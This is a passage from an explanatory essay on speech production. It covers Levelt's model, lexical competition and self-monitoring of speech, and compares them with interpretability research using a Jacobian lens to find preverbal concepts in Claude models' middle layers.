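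Even so, the result is awkward for Levelt's theory, in which speakers choose a word by how well it fits the message, not by how easy it is to produce. It also describes a failure of expression that is easy to miss, because a player who types "blit" for a direction nearer to "pim" has said something roughly right, and an elf with no other information would not know that a better word existed.

Languages also require their speakers to mention certain things. The psychologist Dan Slobin calls the thinking people do to fit an experience to these requirements "thinking for speaking". He asked children and adults to tell the story in a wordless picture book. In one picture, a boy has fallen from a tree while a dog is still running from a swarm of wasps. Speakers of English and Spanish, whose verb forms can distinguish a finished event from one in progress, often marked this difference. German and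 Hebrew have no such verb forms, and their speakers mostly left the difference out, although they could have expressed it another way.

In Levelt's theory, the conceptualiser includes in the message whatever information the language requires. The mismatch is therefore between the message and what the speaker wanted to get across, not between the message and the words. An Italian complaining about noise from next door has to choose between "vicino" and "vicina", and so reveals whether the neighbour is a man or a woman. An English speaker can just say "neighbour". The Italian's words are accurate, but a listener would be wrong to conclude that the neighbour's sex was part of the complaint.

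Slobin's claim is about thinking while preparing to speak, and a language's grammatical requirements may have little effect on how people think at other times. Vigliocco, Vinson and colleagues found in *Grammatical Gender Effects on Cognition* that grammatical gender influenced Italian speakers' judgements of similarity between animals, but not between artefacts. German speakers showed no comparable effect.

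### If sounds influence the choice of word

In the theory of Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, activation passes only from meaning towards sound. In a model that the psychologist Gary Dell published in 1986, it passes both ways. A word activates its sounds, and the sounds send some activation back to every word that contains them. In simplified form, the activation a of a unit j changes at each step like this:

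a(j) now = (1 − q) × a(j) before + sum of w × a(i) before, over all units i connected to j

Here q is the share of activation that fades at each step, and w is the strength of a connection. Suppose a speaker wants to say "cat". "Dog" receives some activation because its meaning is related, and "mat" receives some because it shares two sounds with "cat". "Rat" receives activation for both reasons, so the speaker is more likely to say "rat" by mistake than "dog" or "mat".

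Collections of slips support this. Gary Dell and Peter Reich found in 1981 that mistakes related to the intended word in both meaning and sound, such as "oyster" for "lobster", are more common than chance would predict. They also found that muddled sounds form real words more often than expected by chance. Dell's model explains this too, because in the model a word reinforces the sounds that form it.

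Defenders of strictly separate stages explain both findings by the way speakers check their words before saying them. Speakers are more likely to overlook a mistake if it resembles the right word in two ways or is a real word. The naming times also give some support to separate stages. If sounds keep sending activation back to the lemma, the effect of meaning should continue while the effect of sound begins. In the experiment with the drawings, the effect of meaning had largely gone by the time the effect of sound began. But Schriefers and colleagues admit that a model like Dell's could produce the same pattern if activation faded at suitable rates. Their data restrict such models without ruling them out, and Koranda and colleagues' results fit more easily with a model in which ease of production affects the choice of word. Some leakage between the stages therefore seems likely.

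Speakers still have a message in mind despite the leakage. Cutler (2002), in *Lexical access*, notes that in both models speakers begin with an intended message and turn it into sound in several stages. Saying "rat" is a slip only because the speaker meant to say "cat". If Dell is right, listeners need to be more careful about what they infer from a word, since its sound may have helped get it chosen.

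### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that speaking requires a finished message. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he discusses Levelt's blueprint and asks where the message comes from. If the conceptualiser passes content to the formulator to be put into Dutch or English, then something has already selected and arranged the parts of that content, which is a lot like composing a sentence. The theory would then have moved the hardest part of speaking into the conceptualiser.

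In Dennett's alternative, many words and phrases become active at once and compete to be said. The speaker starts with only a rough aim, which these phrases can make more definite or change. Suppose someone wants to describe how their brother handles money and begins "My brother is very..." "Careful" comes to mind before "mean", and the speaker goes on to describe how sensibly he saves. Before "careful" came to mind, there may have been no fact about which of the two the speaker meant.

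Some of the evidence for Levelt's theory fits Dennett's view equally well. "Stummy" could be what happens when two words compete and neither wins. *Lexical selection in language production* proposes that speakers take the first suitable word to reach a fixed level of activation, and uses this to explain why people give the same picture different names. Words in this model race to that level without inhibiting each other. When an experimenter secretly replaces a word that speakers hear themselves say through headphones, they sometimes accept the new word as their own, which suggests that people may work out what they meant partly by listening.

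The usual reply is that Levelt's theory doesn't require a finished message before speech begins. The components overlap in time, so the conceptualiser can pass on one piece of the message while the next is still undecided. The speaker with the brother could have decided to talk about him and about money without having reached a verdict. Planning piece by piece also lets words influence later content, because speakers hear what they have just said and can build on it. Much of what Dennett describes can happen in Levelt's speaker between one piece and the next.

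The experiments favour Levelt's view that content comes before words within a single piece. The Italian students could recognise the word they had been looking for, so they must have been looking for something fairly specific. Koranda and colleagues' players saw a direction before they typed a word, and sometimes they didn't type the best word for it.

But in all these experiments, the experimenters gave the students the content to express, as a definition, a drawing or an arrow. People giving an opinion of their brother have to come up with the content themselves, and the experiments are little evidence of how definite that content is before they find the words. Dennett's objection is weakest for naming a dog and strongest for talk about character, feelings and reasons, where finding the words may be part of making up one's mind.

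### The intended message as a standard

The intended message is a workable standard for judging a speaker's words when something other than those words shows what the message was. In the compass game, a word can be off by 10 degrees or 20, so words can match the message more or less closely. Several words can also match equally well. "Sofa" and "couch" may express the same content, so choosing one over the other doesn't misreport the message.

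The standard has to apply to a particular piece of content at a particular moment, because the speaker may not have a complete thought in mind when the sentence begins. "Careful" may be a poor match for what the speaker first wanted to say about the brother but a good match for what they wanted to say ten words later. The standard also can't cover everything the words convey. The Italian's message included the neighbour's sex because the grammar required it, so a listener can't learn anything from that detail about the purpose of the complaint.

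Judging whether a speaker's words match their message requires evidence of the message besides those words. Otherwise, we would conclude that everyone who says "cat" means cat, including people who had a kitten in mind. Asking the speaker afterwards only partly solves this, since by then they may have come to believe the word was what they meant all along. Koranda and colleagues didn't need the speaker's opinion because they could compare the word with the arrow on the screen. When someone explains why they turned down a job, other people have no such reference and must rely on what else the person said and did. That evidence may not settle whether the person had a definite reason in mind before putting one into words.

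## Whether a transformer represents what it will say before choosing words

Researchers can look for a language model's intended content in the activations that come before a word, although the model has no arrow like the one in the compass game to show what it means. If a transformer has something like a preverbal message, it should be present before the model chooses a word, and changing it should change the word. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such content in the Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

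### Reading an activation with the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Zaman and Srivastava used to find traces of the professor's hint, applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate activation as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers represent things differently, so the logit lens often produces gibberish there. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activation, then applies the final matrix.

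The estimate starts from a small change. Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the final-layer vector at this position and at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, the shift is close to a matrix multiplied by δ:

shift in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] × δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number at layer ℓ changes.

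A Jacobian from a single text reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general disposition to say a word, so they averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale the result, and apply the final matrix W, which is called the unembedding:

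lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores go to the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, shows why including later words matters with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches his name, so "basketball" is already active there, although it is an unlikely next word. According to the review, most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in Anthropic's tests comes from including later positions.

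Averaging also removes things. As an invented example, suppose that a nudge in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of two texts, while a nudge in another direction raises it by 3 in the first text and lowers it by 3 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens picks up only the first direction, even though the second has a larger effect in both texts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out the general rule. For a direction v of length one,

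size of J(ℓ)v = a(v) × ρ₁(v) × ρ₂(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect, ρ₁ is how steady the effect is from token to token, and ρ₂ is how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1, and ρ₂ is zero for the second direction in the example. The lens therefore favours lasting content, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes with every word, such as the part of speech. A speaker's message would be lasting content. But the lens would favour such content even in a model without anything like a message, so finding it is weak evidence of a message until someone intervenes on the model.

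At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, which is a row of W × J(ℓ). The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding up a few of these vectors in positive amounts:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no c below 0 and k usually at most 25

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without a limit on the number of vectors, one could rebuild almost any activation and the definition would exclude almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues set the limit at 25 by adding vectors until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point they can build within that limit. For a text about spiders, this part might be three units of "spider", two of "legs" and one of "web", leaving a large remainder of the activation that no small set of words captures.

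### What the lens finds at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third, the lens mostly lists noise. From about layer 38 to about layer 92, it lists recognisable concepts, many of which appear in neither the input nor the output. In the last few layers, it lists the next token instead.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied it correctly. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens listed "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery" in the middle layers, and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly" replaced the fruit words.

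The researchers also found evidence, without using the lens, that the model's processing changes near layer 38. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it was close to the activation for one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly even.

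It is less clear that the early layers contain nothing a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues leave open the possibility that the J-lens fails there, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a reason it might. In that paper, Yan, Ding and colleagues treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's average future state, and they found that in the open model Qwen3-8B the error grows with distance from the final layer. Ostrow and colleagues object that part of this argument assumes activations follow a bell curve, when real ones include extreme outliers. But the lens could fail in early layers even without that assumption, because a single matrix only crudely approximates dozens of layers.

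One experiment supports a division roughly like Levelt's, with the middle layers as the conceptualiser and the last ones as the formulator. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. When they removed the "France" vector from layers 75 to 92, the model became less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When they removed it from layers 38 to 54, the model could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. The late vector behaves like a word the model is about to say, while the earlier one behaves more like content it uses to decide what to say.

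The match with Levelt is rough, though. His formulator handles agreement, word order and sound as well as word choice. In the model, the middle layers contain a lot of information about grammar outside the J-space. The early layers process the incoming text, a job Levelt would assign to comprehension. The boundary between the middle and last bands is also blurred. The lens gets slowly better at predicting the next token through the middle layers before its success jumps, and Gurnee and colleagues admit they have no principled definition of where one band ends. Yan and colleagues tried to split the lens into a part that predicts nearby tokens and a part that picks up concepts, but the two grew stronger and weaker together.

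### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the concepts in the lens affect what the model says, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again and exchanged soccer for rugby inside the activations. If an activation contains an amount c₁ of the soccer vector v₁ and c₂ of the rugby vector v₂, the swap is

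new h = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

Amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5, and nothing else in the activation would change. The model now said "Rugby".

This alone isn't very surprising, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. Some other direction that represents rugby might have worked just as well. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to a request such as "Tell me about rugby", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space part and the rest, then scaled both parts to the same size and tried each in the swap. The J-space part had held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but it had by far the larger effect on what the model named.

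They ran a similar test on facts that take two steps to recall. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They tested such swaps on 50 prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

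For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers again built a vector for the unspoken step without the lens and split it in two. These are the success rates for both tasks:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the model's top five | Two-step facts: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |
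| The rest, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The rest of the vector affects two-step facts, but most of this effect disappears when the concept's J-space amounts are held fixed. This suggests that the rest of the vector works mainly by altering the J-space in later layers.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "spider" might resemble the vector for "8", so that swapping in "ant" would also bring in some "6". If so, the spider swap and the answer swap should take effect at the same depth, but the spider swap worked about 17 per cent earlier. The outside reviewer found this convincing for Claude, but on repeating the test with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests two-step questions by moving a state from one text's run into another's. The number of answers that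 combined a link from the first text with a fact from the second rose from 77 to 513 out of 1,024.

A speaker can use the same concept in many different sentences, and some lens vectors also work across contexts. Replacing the France vector with the China vector made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at ordinary strength, and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that the lens misses.

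### English concepts behind a Chinese answer

If the content comes before the words, a model might represent it the same way whatever language it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the antonym of 小 (small), and it answered 大 (big). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" but left the Chinese vectors unchanged, the model answered 长 (long). Ostrow and colleagues note that earlier work with the logit lens had found an English-like stage in multilingual models.

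This example is good evidence that the content was more than the Chinese word the model was about to produce. The outside review is more cautious about whether the model "thinks in English". Words with the same meaning probably have similar vectors in both languages, and English words may score higher only because they are more common. If the vectors for "long" and 长 are similar, adding the first also adds some of the second, so the swap could work without any translation step. The reviewer still thinks the results as a whole favour English as the default for Claude, and suspects that Chinese models use a mixture.

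In Levelt's theory, the message already depends on the speaker's language, so a Tzeltal speaker has TRAVERSE where a Dutch speaker has LEFT. If a model's middle layers do use English concepts by default, a model writing Tzeltal might instead start from LEFT and have to adapt it later. Some middle-layer representations may still differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports differences in how models represent the assistant's character.

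### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and read the lens at the start of the next line. It showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the plan also affected a word before the rhyme.

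This is evidence that the model plans ahead, but it is weaker evidence of a preverbal message. "Fight" is in the plan partly because it sounds like "night". In Levelt's theory, speakers retrieve a word's sound last, so someone who has settled on a rhyme has already chosen the word. A human poet may also choose the rhyming word first and then look for something to say that leads up to it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into forward planning, in which the model represents a target word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the target. For instance, a model that is going to answer "elephant" needs to write "an" first. The paper reports evidence of both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where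 replacing the activation changes the rhyme. A model might hold information about the rhyme at the end of the first line without using it from that position.

Other experiments suggest that some models plan less than Claude appears to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, strengthening the features for a different rhyme changed the last word of a line and some of the words before it. To test whether those earlier words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and had the model finish each, with the new rhyme's features still strengthened. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the changes to the earlier words hadn't made the rhyme easier to reach.

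*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan for the rhyme at the line break in small open models. Over 8,640 composed lines, interventions at the line break didn't affect the rhyme, but the same interventions did change it when applied as the model wrote the rhyming word. The models were hundreds of times smaller than the Claude model in earlier rhyme research, so planning may appear only in larger models. The small models may also have had a plan in a form the method couldn't detect. Or they may improvise, a little like Dennett's speaker, who finds out what to say on reaching the word.

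Couplets are also a special case, because the form demands a certain kind of ending. Outside poetry, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to pick an item from a category but not reveal it yet. Across seven such prompts, the item it later named was usually at or near the top of the lens's ranking while the model was still reading the request.

### Information the model uses but doesn't report

A speaker can use information that isn't part of the message. Saying "witte stip" requires the gender of "stip", but the speaker doesn't have to think about gender. Gurnee and colleagues found something comparable in how a model uses the language of a passage. They gave the model a Spanish text that never mentioned Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations during different tasks. The model then named French as the passage's language and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that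 language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the word for the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but only naming the language and answering questions based on it depended on that word.

Line width is a clearer case, because the information wasn't in the J-space at all until somebody asked for it. When Claude continues a text with lines of about 46 characters, it breaks its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must somehow track their length. Yet the lens listed no numbers anywhere in the text, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

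When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered F, for "forty-six", and after the swap it answered S. Numbers appeared in the lens even more often for this question than when the model had to state the count, although it never wrote a number. Results for eleven passages followed this pattern.

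The model's access to the line width depends partly on what it is asked. It uses the width when continuing a text, but puts it in the form from which it reports only when asked about it. The experiments don't show whether the reported number comes from the same internal count that decides the line breaks or from a new count made when the model sees the question. Gurnee and colleagues say that they haven't identified what causes information to enter the J-space. Someone who has typed a tidy paragraph could count the letters afterwards and report the right number without reporting how they decided where to break the lines. A correct answer of 46 therefore shows that the model can report the width, but not that it can report how it chose the line breaks.

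An instruction can also change the J-space without changing the rest of the model's activations. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" ranked high in the lens's list. A probe for programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded to this instruction but responded strongly to real Python code. The instruction seems to have added Python to the J-space without changing how the model processed the code. The reverse also happens. A sentence in the past tense strongly affected a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

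The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step facts fell almost to zero, but the model judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. On ordinary text it stayed fluent but lost specific inferences from the context, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks the model can still do "automatic". But they define automatic partly as whatever doesn't need the J-space, and they can't yet predict which new tasks will be automatic.

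### Repeating the experiments on other models

The outside review reproduced several of the main effects on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the average. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tried the spider example on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The lens listed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, before switching to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens found "spider" only after layer 26. The article reproduced the reading but not the swap, so it can't show that Gemma used the concept. *JLence*, an independent implementation for a Mac, covers four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt on an old, small model.

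The method therefore isn't limited to Claude, but researchers don't yet know how its results depend on a model's size and training. The most detailed causal tests used Anthropic's models, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

### Whether the content is preverbal

Some J-space content is preverbal in Levelt's sense, even though the J-lens defines every direction by a token. Levelt's message also consists of concepts that have words, and is preverbal only because the speaker hasn't yet chosen which words to say. In J-space, "spider" leads to the answer "8", and "big" leads to 大. In both cases, the model uses a concept that has a word but says a different word.

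A direction's label may still describe its content poorly. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that a model needs consistent directions for concepts used in many parts of its computation, and that a concept's direction tends to line up with its word because the model sometimes has to say that word. The lens would then find the concept through the word, even though the two are different. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) supports this reading with evidence that the geometry of the J-space in language models approximately matches that in vision models after a rotation. Spelling and grammar are unlikely to explain this match, so the J-space probably reflects something about the things that words stand for. However, Anthropic found that training a model in what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect also changed its behaviour when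 nobody interrupted, which suggests a close tie between what a model could say and how it reasons.

The lens can also miss ideas that have no single token. When a prompt depends on the unspoken idea of photosynthesis, the lens shows at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried building vectors for longer words from passages in which the word would naturally come next. With these vectors they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the ordinary lens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases. In that model, the reviewer found a token meaning "what does it mean" in the lens after ambiguous sentences, and weakening it and similar tokens made the model worse at working out the context. An English vocabulary has no single token for this phrase, so the same content might be present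 in another model but not appear in the lens.

A more serious gap is that the lens doesn't show structure. Levelt's message specifies who did what to whom and whether the speaker is asserting or asking, while the lens gives only a list of words. If it showed "dog", "bite" and "man", we couldn't tell from the list which of them did the biting. The model evidently tracks such relations, since it writes sentences that get them right, but the J-space as Gurnee and colleagues define it doesn't capture them. They think a richer structure may exist on top of the list. Methods that translate activations into whole sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, may reveal more of it, but they can also produce false details. For now, the J-space looks more like the lexical concepts that go into a message than the message itself.

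The model has no separate conceptualiser either. The J-space is a set of directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, contrast it with the brain, where, according to their theory, a dedicated population of neurons makes information widely available; *J-Space* summarises their comparison. Some attention heads do seem to specialise in J-space content. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that best relay lens vectors between positions, a third of the top 25 words in the lens changed at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14 per cent when they switched off as many random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

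The J-space also holds at most about a tenth of the variance in the activations, which limits what we can learn from the lens's list of words. Much of the rest is low-level information, such as which variable a loop is counting or which digit of a page number comes next, but it also includes most of the model's representation of rugby. Still, the swaps show that a small share of the variance can determine an answer, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share, large or small.

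Finally, a speaker keeps a piece of the message in mind while the formulator works through the words, whereas a transformer computes its state afresh at every token. Content can persist across tokens, but it can also vanish quickly. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list of animals turned into a list of colours, the animals were nearly gone after one colour. The lens may therefore show different content at "from the white dot" than it does three tokens later, so a researcher comparing a model's words with its intended content has to specify the token at which that content was represented.

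## How speakers check their own speech

A speaker who keeps part of the message in mind while talking can compare it with the words they say. The speaker who said "rechts" and then "linksaf" quickly noticed the wrong word. Psychologists disagree about how people do this. How they do it affects how far we can trust someone who tells us what they meant, because a speaker who checks words against a remembered intention has evidence that a listener lacks.

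### What Levelt found in 959 repairs

Levelt took his repairs from 53 speakers, who each described the same 53 patterns. They repaired something in about one description out of three. One of them said, in Dutch, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". After the trouble spot, "left", the speaker says three more syllables ("again to") before breaking off, and fills the gap with "uh", which Levelt calls an editing term. The speaker then goes back to "from" and replaces "left" with "pink".

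Only 42 per cent of the repairs corrected a mistake. In another 30 per cent, the speaker had said something true but not quite suitable. One said "a blue spot" and then "a blue disc", and another said "in the middle" and then added "of the paper", because a listener might have thought the speaker meant the middle of the pattern. A quarter changed nothing, as in "then right, uh, grey". Some of these may be errors that speakers caught before saying them, though there is no way to tell from the tapes.

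Levelt measured delays in syllables. In repairs that changed something, speakers broke off inside the trouble word in 18 per cent of cases, right after it in about half, and at least one syllable later in 30 per cent. He proposed that people stop as soon as they detect trouble, so a late stop would mean that they noticed late. If they had instead noticed at once and talked on to finish the phrase, late stops would have fallen at the end of a phrase more often than immediate ones. They did so less often, with 66 per cent of late stops falling there compared with 74 per cent of immediate ones.

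Both figures were higher than the 58 per cent he found at comparable points in sentences without repairs, so Levelt suspected that speakers pay more attention to errors towards the end of a phrase. He checked this by going through all 2,809 descriptions for wrong colour names. Speakers had corrected 218 and let 254 stand:

share corrected = 218 / (218 + 254) = 46 per cent

Speakers corrected 57 per cent of their wrong colour names when the name was the last word of its phrase, but as few as 15 per cent when more of the phrase was still to come.

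Speakers usually stop as soon as they notice a problem, but they may finish the current word first. They broke off inside the problem word in 23 per cent of repairs to errors, but in only 7 per cent of repairs to words that were merely unsuitable. Levelt's explanation is that breaking off a word signals to the listener that it is wrong, so speakers finish words that are not wrong. When speakers stop therefore depends partly on what they want the listener to understand.

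Listeners can also learn about the trouble from the editing term a speaker chooses. Speakers used "nee" (no) and "sorry" mostly for errors, and never used "dus" (so) for one. "Uh" was more common the sooner they stopped. When speakers repaired a wrong word, "uh" followed 33 per cent of stops inside the word, 24 per cent of stops right after it and 15 per cent of later stops.

### The perceptual loop

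Levelt explains these repairs with a perceptual loop, the part of his blueprint that feeds speakers' own speech back through comprehension. The loop lets speakers compare what they hear themselves say, aloud or inwardly, with the message they intended, which is still in working memory. Through comprehension, they can also notice that "in the middle" is ambiguous, just as they would if someone else had said it.

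Levelt gives two reasons for preferring this theory. First, people can already detect slips, bad grammar and ambiguity in what others say, so a second set of detectors for their own speech would be redundant. Second, speakers presumably can't attend to what happens inside the formulator. He cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people can attend to the end products of their mental processes but not to the processes themselves.

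To him, the delays seemed to support the theory. If a monitor could inspect each word as the formulator retrieved it, there would be no obvious reason for it to signal an error several words later. But he added that none of his findings is close to decisive.

The argument from access doesn't rule out that the brain uses information from inside the formulator to catch errors, even if speakers could never report that information. People can't attend to most of the information that keeps them upright, yet their bodies use it to correct their balance.

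### Checks inside the production system

Several rival theories put the check there. The psychologist Donald MacKay proposed a network in which an error activates units that don't yet stand for any established combination, and this unusual activation makes the speaker aware of the error. He also argued that the perceptual loop could not detect a speaker saying "table" instead of "chair", because "table" sounds fine. Levelt (1992), in *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, replied that a listener who sees someone point at a chair and say "table" notices the error from the word's meaning, and that speakers can notice their own errors the same way.

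He conceded, though, that both theories were hard to disprove. One possible test is to look for speakers who mishear a correct word of their own and "correct" it to the same word, which should sometimes happen if they check by listening. Levelt remembered doing this himself, but apparently nobody had looked for such cases, which would look like simple repetitions in a collection of slips.

The most detailed rival is the conflict account that Nozari, Dell and Schwartz published in 2011, which Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) describe in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*. While a speaker is choosing a word, several are active. Normally one is much more active than the rest, but when the speaker makes an error, two or more tend to be highly active at once. To take invented numbers, conflict would be low if "left" had nine units of activation and "right" had one, and high if they had five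 and a half and five. To detect a likely error, the brain needs only to register that conflict is high. In simulations, a suitable threshold caught about half the errors and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1 per cent of correct words.

A monitor of this kind doesn't need access to the speaker's intended message. Someone could stop at "rechts" just because "links" was nearly as active. But the monitor would miss a wrong word that was much more active than its alternatives, and it probably wouldn't lead anyone to add "of the paper". Nearly a third of the repairs Levelt studied were of that last kind.

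Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that the conflict account also doesn't explain how a speaker finds the right word after detecting an error. For slips in single speech sounds, Nooteboom and Quené, in *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, suggest that the correction is one of the word forms that were already competing with the wrong one, and that it becomes less active the later the speaker detects the slip.

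Other theories rely on prediction. In Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's forward model, speakers predict the meaning, grammar and sound of what they are about to say, then compare the prediction with what they produce. The prediction has to be simpler than the utterance, or it wouldn't be ready first. But if it leaves out whether a consonant is voiced, speakers can't use it to notice that they said "d" for "t". And if it were both fast and complete, they would hardly need the slower process. Gregory Hickok's version covers only sounds and movements, where the evidence for prediction is much better. According to a 2024 review, *On the interplay between speech perception and production*, speakers use learned predictions to adjust their voice and articulation before and just after they start to speak. They use what they hear to keep the predictions accurate. These adjustments help someone pronounce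 "rechts" properly, but don't help them notice that they meant "links".

Some accounts combine comprehension and conflict. In Nozari and colleagues' account, speakers check their overt speech by listening and use conflict only for the inner check. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, argues instead that speakers use comprehension for both checks. Gauvin and Hartsuiker propose separate networks for producing and perceiving words, with links between them and a conflict check in each. In their model, conflict also strengthens whichever words are active, which can lead the speaker to select the right one.

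### Evidence from timing, stopping and brain damage

Speakers often interrupt an error sooner than the estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds it takes to hear a word, recognise it as wrong and stop. In one set of experiments, the times from the start of an error to the interruption formed two clusters about 500 milliseconds apart, with the first centred near 140 milliseconds. One of Levelt's speakers said only the "v" of "verticale" before changing to "horizontale". People must therefore be able to check speech before they hear it. Either Levelt's inner loop or a check on conflict would allow this.

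Robert Hartsuiker and Herman Kolk tested whether the inner loop would be fast enough. They simulated Levelt's theory, with some changes to how speakers stop and restart, using estimates of how long each step takes. The simulation reproduced the short intervals, but when they removed the inner loop, the intervals became much longer than in real speech. So a perceptual check is fast enough, although this doesn't show that people use one.

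Loud noise in the speakers' ears did not reduce the number of late detections, so hearing can't have produced most of them. This counts against the natural explanation that the early cluster comes from inner speech and the late cluster from hearing.

Noise had a clearer effect in an older experiment by James Lackner and Betty Tuller. Speakers who couldn't hear themselves detected fewer of their errors but detected them faster, which Levelt takes as evidence of a shorter inner route. Noise reduced detection of errors in where the tongue or lips closed, such as "d" for "g", from 92 to 84 per cent. It reduced detection of voicing errors, such as "d" for "t", from 72 to 19 per cent. Levelt attributes the larger drop to voicing's large effect on the sound, which noise covers. Gauvin and Hartsuiker think that speakers may also have felt the position of their tongue, which would be a third route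 besides inner speech and hearing.

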